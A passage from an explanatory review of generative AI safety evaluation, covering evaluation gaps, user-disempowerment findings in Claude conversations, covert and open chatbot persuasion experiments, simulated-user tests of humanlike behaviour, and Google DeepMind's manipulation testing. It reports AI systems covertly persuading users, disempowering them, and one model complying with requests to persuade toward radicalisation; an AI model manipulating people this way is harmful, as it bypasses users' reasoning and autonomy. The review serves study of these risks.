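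Users' ratings are a poor substitute for such evidence. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the ones with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own. But users who had apparently acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations well, so a company that judged safety by user satisfaction would miss them.

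In the rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or people were rating different kinds of conversations.

### Persuasion over eight weeks

Researchers can also run an experiment during ordinary use, which makes it somewhat more realistic while keeping random assignment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

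Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. The one open conversation moved it by 21.

These results don't rule out harm building up over time, because the two treatments differed in openness and intensity as well as duration. The open conversation was devoted to the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise it, and some may rarely have done so. The 1-point figure is a realistic estimate of how much such a chatbot would shift its users' views overall, but it doesn't measure how persuasive each covert argument was.

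Other research suggests that openness is the less important difference. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with an AI that argued against it. When they were told in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by about 9 points, which was not detectably less than without the warning. If the same holds for economic policy, the open conversation probably persuaded people mainly through its concentrated discussion. Researchers could test this by comparing open and covert persuasion in conversations of the same length on the same subject.

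The effect of a single conversation also fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, a 21-point shift would shrink to about 8 points, still well above 1 point.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world. The eight-week result supports this for one covert chatbot and one economic policy. The wider claim rests on a lack of reported cases, but a shift of about a point would be very hard to notice without a control group. A finding about political opinions also doesn't establish what happens to people who seek out an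 AI's advice on their health, savings or relationships.

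## The gaps in existing evaluations and how far they have closed

Studies of users were rare in 2023. To measure this, Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They counted any set of inputs with a way of scoring the outputs, and any use of a method such as adversarial testing or a user study. They left out tests that might suit generative AI but had no reported results from a generative AI system.

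The authors labelled each evaluation by the harm it addressed, its layer in the framework and the kind of output it examined. According to Weidinger and Isaac, 85.6% of the evaluations belonged to the capability layer, 9.1% to the human interaction layer and 5.3% to the systemic impact layer.

### Three gaps

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" calls the shortage of evaluations beyond the capability layer the context gap. It also describes a coverage gap, because several harms had few evaluations or none. Evaluations were scarcest for leaks of private or dangerous information, socioeconomic and environmental harms, and harms to human autonomy, which include manipulation and overreliance. Even where evaluations were plentiful, they were narrow. Several tests for discrimination considered only gender or skin colour, leaving out age, religion, disability, nationality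 and class.

The remaining gap was a lack of evaluations for output other than text. Three quarters of the evaluations examined text, only four examined audio, and none examined video. This matters for the human interaction layer because people can react differently to the same content in different media. The 2023 paper cites research by Sundar and colleagues in which users believed synthetic misinformation more readily as video than as text.

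### A wider search

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, repeated the exercise more systematically and reviewed over 200 evaluations.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 10 October 2023 | 15 December 2023 |
| How the authors found evaluations | Their own and their reviewers' knowledge | Database searches, developers' documents, citations and public submissions |
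| Evaluations of unfair representation and toxic content | 83 | 95 |
| Share of these that tested links between gender and occupation | 17% | 23% |
| Harms with the largest shortages | Information and safety, human autonomy, socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use, human autonomy, socioeconomic and environmental |

The three gaps remained, and the wider search found little more variety in the tests for unfair representation. However, the 2024 survey is not independent confirmation, because all thirteen of the first survey's authors worked on it and its cut-off was only two months later.

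Rauh and colleagues found few evaluations of harms to human autonomy, such as manipulation and overreliance, but those that existed were more likely than most to involve users. The context and coverage gaps are therefore probably linked. A team that can only run automated tests can do little to measure dependence on a chatbot, so it is likely to study something else.

### What the counts leave out

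Rauh and colleagues did not check the quality of the evaluations they included, or whether researchers had collected data from people ethically. A careless user study therefore counts as much as a rigorous one. The surveys also missed unpublished work. Companies seldom publish their user research, so the 9.1% may understate how often they tested AI systems with users.

Percentages can also mislead about progress. Suppose a survey finds 200 evaluations, of which 171 concern capability, 18 human interaction and 11 systemic impact. If capability evaluations then triple while human interaction evaluations double, the human interaction share falls from 9% to about 6%. Benchmarks take little effort to produce, so this could easily happen.

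Counting evaluations also cannot show how many would be enough. One good study of skill loss might be more useful than ten that repeat each other. Weidinger and colleagues accept that the number of evaluations is a poor measure of coverage, but they regard having none as a clear sign that evaluators cannot yet test for a harm.

### Why capability tests dominated

Rauh and colleagues attribute the context gap partly to AI practitioners preferring the automated benchmarks they already know. Companies also disclosed mainly capability test results when they announced new models. Outside researchers could send prompts to a commercial model and study its answers, but they usually could not see its training data or filters.

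Weidinger and colleagues also describe a trade-off between realism and expense. A developer can run a benchmark repeatedly while training a model, but a study that follows people in their workplace for months is slow, and its results apply mainly to that workplace.

Reusing old tests also helps keep evaluation narrow. Researchers created the Winogender and WinoBias datasets to study how language models identify whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted them as general tests of social bias, although the datasets measure only associations between gender and occupation. Researchers then built new tests for image generators around the same associations.

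Rauh and colleagues think the context gap can be closed with existing methods from psychology, ethnography and research on human-computer interaction. Using these methods requires money, staff with different training and time to set up collaborations. A cheaper option is to have language models write test prompts and grade the answers. This can extend testing to more kinds of harmful output, but it does not show what happens to users.

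### Who should test, and who can check

Weidinger and colleagues give the main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to test it. Companies that build models should evaluate capability. Companies that build products should evaluate human interaction, because they can adapt a model to a particular use and often have data on how customers use it. The authors think governments, civil society groups and other outsiders are often best placed to evaluate systemic impact, and may also be well placed to test products with users in high-stakes fields. In practice, the same company often builds both the model and the product, as Google does with Gemini.

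This gives much of the work to companies that have a financial interest in the result and control the data outsiders would need to check it. This conflict of interest is especially awkward at the human interaction layer because users may approve of conversations that could harm them, as user ratings in Anthropic's study of Claude suggest. A company that found such a pattern might have to make its product less popular to fix it.

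Interviews with developers suggest that commercial incentives affect what companies disclose. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found that developers gave low priority to disclosing matters such as data sources, costs and content moderators' labour unless disclosure helped with product adoption or legal compliance. These matters are not harms to users, but the same incentives probably affect what companies disclose about such harms.

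Weidinger and colleagues want companies to give safety evaluation to well-staffed teams that are separate from the developers and report to people who can act on the results. They also want independent evaluators, who should keep some tests secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them. Secrecy is probably less important in studies of users, since it is harder to train a model to produce a result that depends on how hundreds of people behave. A bigger risk in these studies is that a company chooses participants, tasks or comparison groups that make its model look safer. Outsiders can spot this only if the company publishes the study's design.

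Independent researchers can already recruit people to use a public chatbot, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or to see how customers' conversations develop over months.

### The dispute over simulated users

If a language model could stand in for users, testing would be much cheaper and wouldn't expose anyone to harm. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues insisted on human participants. Two of them, Weidinger and Verena Rieser, later helped develop a test that uses simulated users and checks the results against an experiment with people.

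Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured 14 humanlike behaviours, such as expressing empathy, claiming to have feelings or referring to a body. They wrote 120 opening messages and adapted each to eight situations involving friendship, life coaching, career development or everyday planning. This produced 960 conversations with each of four models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Another instance of Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user for five turns. The researchers then used three language models to check each reply for 13 of the behaviours, and measured the last by counting words such as "I".

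All four models behaved similarly, mostly building rapport with the user and referring to themselves in the first person. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening turn, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed many of them. A humanlike reply also made humanlike behaviour more likely in the next reply.

To check whether these behaviours affect people, the researchers recruited 1,101 adults to chat with Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They instructed the model to behave in a very humanlike way with 565 participants and to avoid such behaviour with the other 536. The first group rated the chatbot's humanlikeness at 4 on average on a five-point scale, and the second group rated it at 3.25. The first group was also somewhat more likely to treat the chatbot as a person in their written descriptions.

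The experiment shows that humanlike behaviour makes people see a chatbot as more human, but it is weaker evidence that simulated users can replace real ones. The researchers had told the model how humanlike to be, so they could probably have predicted which version people would find more human without a simulation. A harder test would rank several unmodified models using simulated conversations, then check whether real users ranked them the same way.

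It is also unclear how closely the simulated user resembled real ones. Raters who read 290 of the conversations scored it 4.46 out of 5 for how humanlike it seemed, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots. But a simulator can sound human without behaving like real users. In the medical study described earlier, simulated patients got better results from chatbots than real people did.

Finally, the experiment measured perceptions, not harm. Someone may find a chatbot humanlike without trusting it too much or coming to depend on it. Showing that the perception leads to either harm would take another experiment, perhaps a much longer one.

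The disagreement is smaller than it appears. Under the 2023 framework, a conversation with a simulated user is a capability test, because evaluators observe only the model. The human experiment belongs to the human interaction layer and links the model's behaviour to its effect on people. So far, the evidence for that link comes from short English conversations with a 2024 model, and the link may not hold for longer conversations, other languages or other models.

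### Research since the surveys

A newer and larger census by Reuel and colleagues cannot show whether the 9.1% has risen, because it excluded effects on people and society that depend on how a model is used. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Between July and October 2025, the team searched for developers' release reports for 186 models and found 248 later sources, most of them entirely from outside groups. On these topics, the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined for bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously.

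Individual research programmes provide clearer evidence of growth. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the persuasiveness of 19 models on more than 700 political issues in three experiments with over 76,000 people. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) put the number of participants across the institute's wider research on AI influence at nearly 100,000. That research also covered deception and AI systems that seek a relationship with the user. In studies that followed people over time, participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

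These studies are far larger than most experiments on users, but having more participants doesn't mean that researchers have covered more harms. Counting the 76,000 people in the political experiments, about three quarters of the participants took part in research on a single kind of influence.

Evaluation of speech has progressed somewhat. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, using text and speech in five languages. The institute modelled its questions on how real users probe an AI's identity. The benchmark is a more realistic capability test, but it does not study users.

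### Testing before release

Even with more research, companies may not test new models with users before releasing them. The clearest example of such testing is Google's work on manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google tests each new frontier model for signs that it is approaching these levels, and tests later versions if their abilities have increased materially.

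Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) states that the model was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it did not reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) published the nine manipulation experiments described earlier and explained that it bases its testing of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on such evaluations.

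This goes a long way towards what the 2023 paper recommended. Google DeepMind measures the effect on people, repeats the test for new models and has a threshold meant to trigger action. But it calls both the threshold and its assessment of manipulation exploratory. Comparing a model with its predecessors can also miss a gradual rise over several generations, which makes the level of the threshold very important.

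The framework also focuses on the results of manipulation, such as financial or psychological damage, rather than on the wrong of bypassing someone's reasoning. A model can therefore be very willing to manipulate and still stay below the threshold. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test in which Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone on harmful topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never did so on extreme topics. The test measured whether models try to persuade, not whether they succeed, so it does not contradict Google's result.

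Google's report also drew on a study of people for a different risk, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. In a randomised trial, Panoplia Laboratories compared how novices performed laboratory tasks with language models or with internet access alone. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, and the results were preliminary. Testing before release is difficult in practice because a new model may be ready before researchers have finished studying people who used the old one.

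The framework's risk domains are manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI research, with misalignment as an exploratory area. They do not include overreliance or emotional dependence, so a finding that Gemini had made its users less skilled or more isolated would not, in itself, count as reaching one of the framework's critical levels. Google DeepMind has other safety practices for risks outside the framework.
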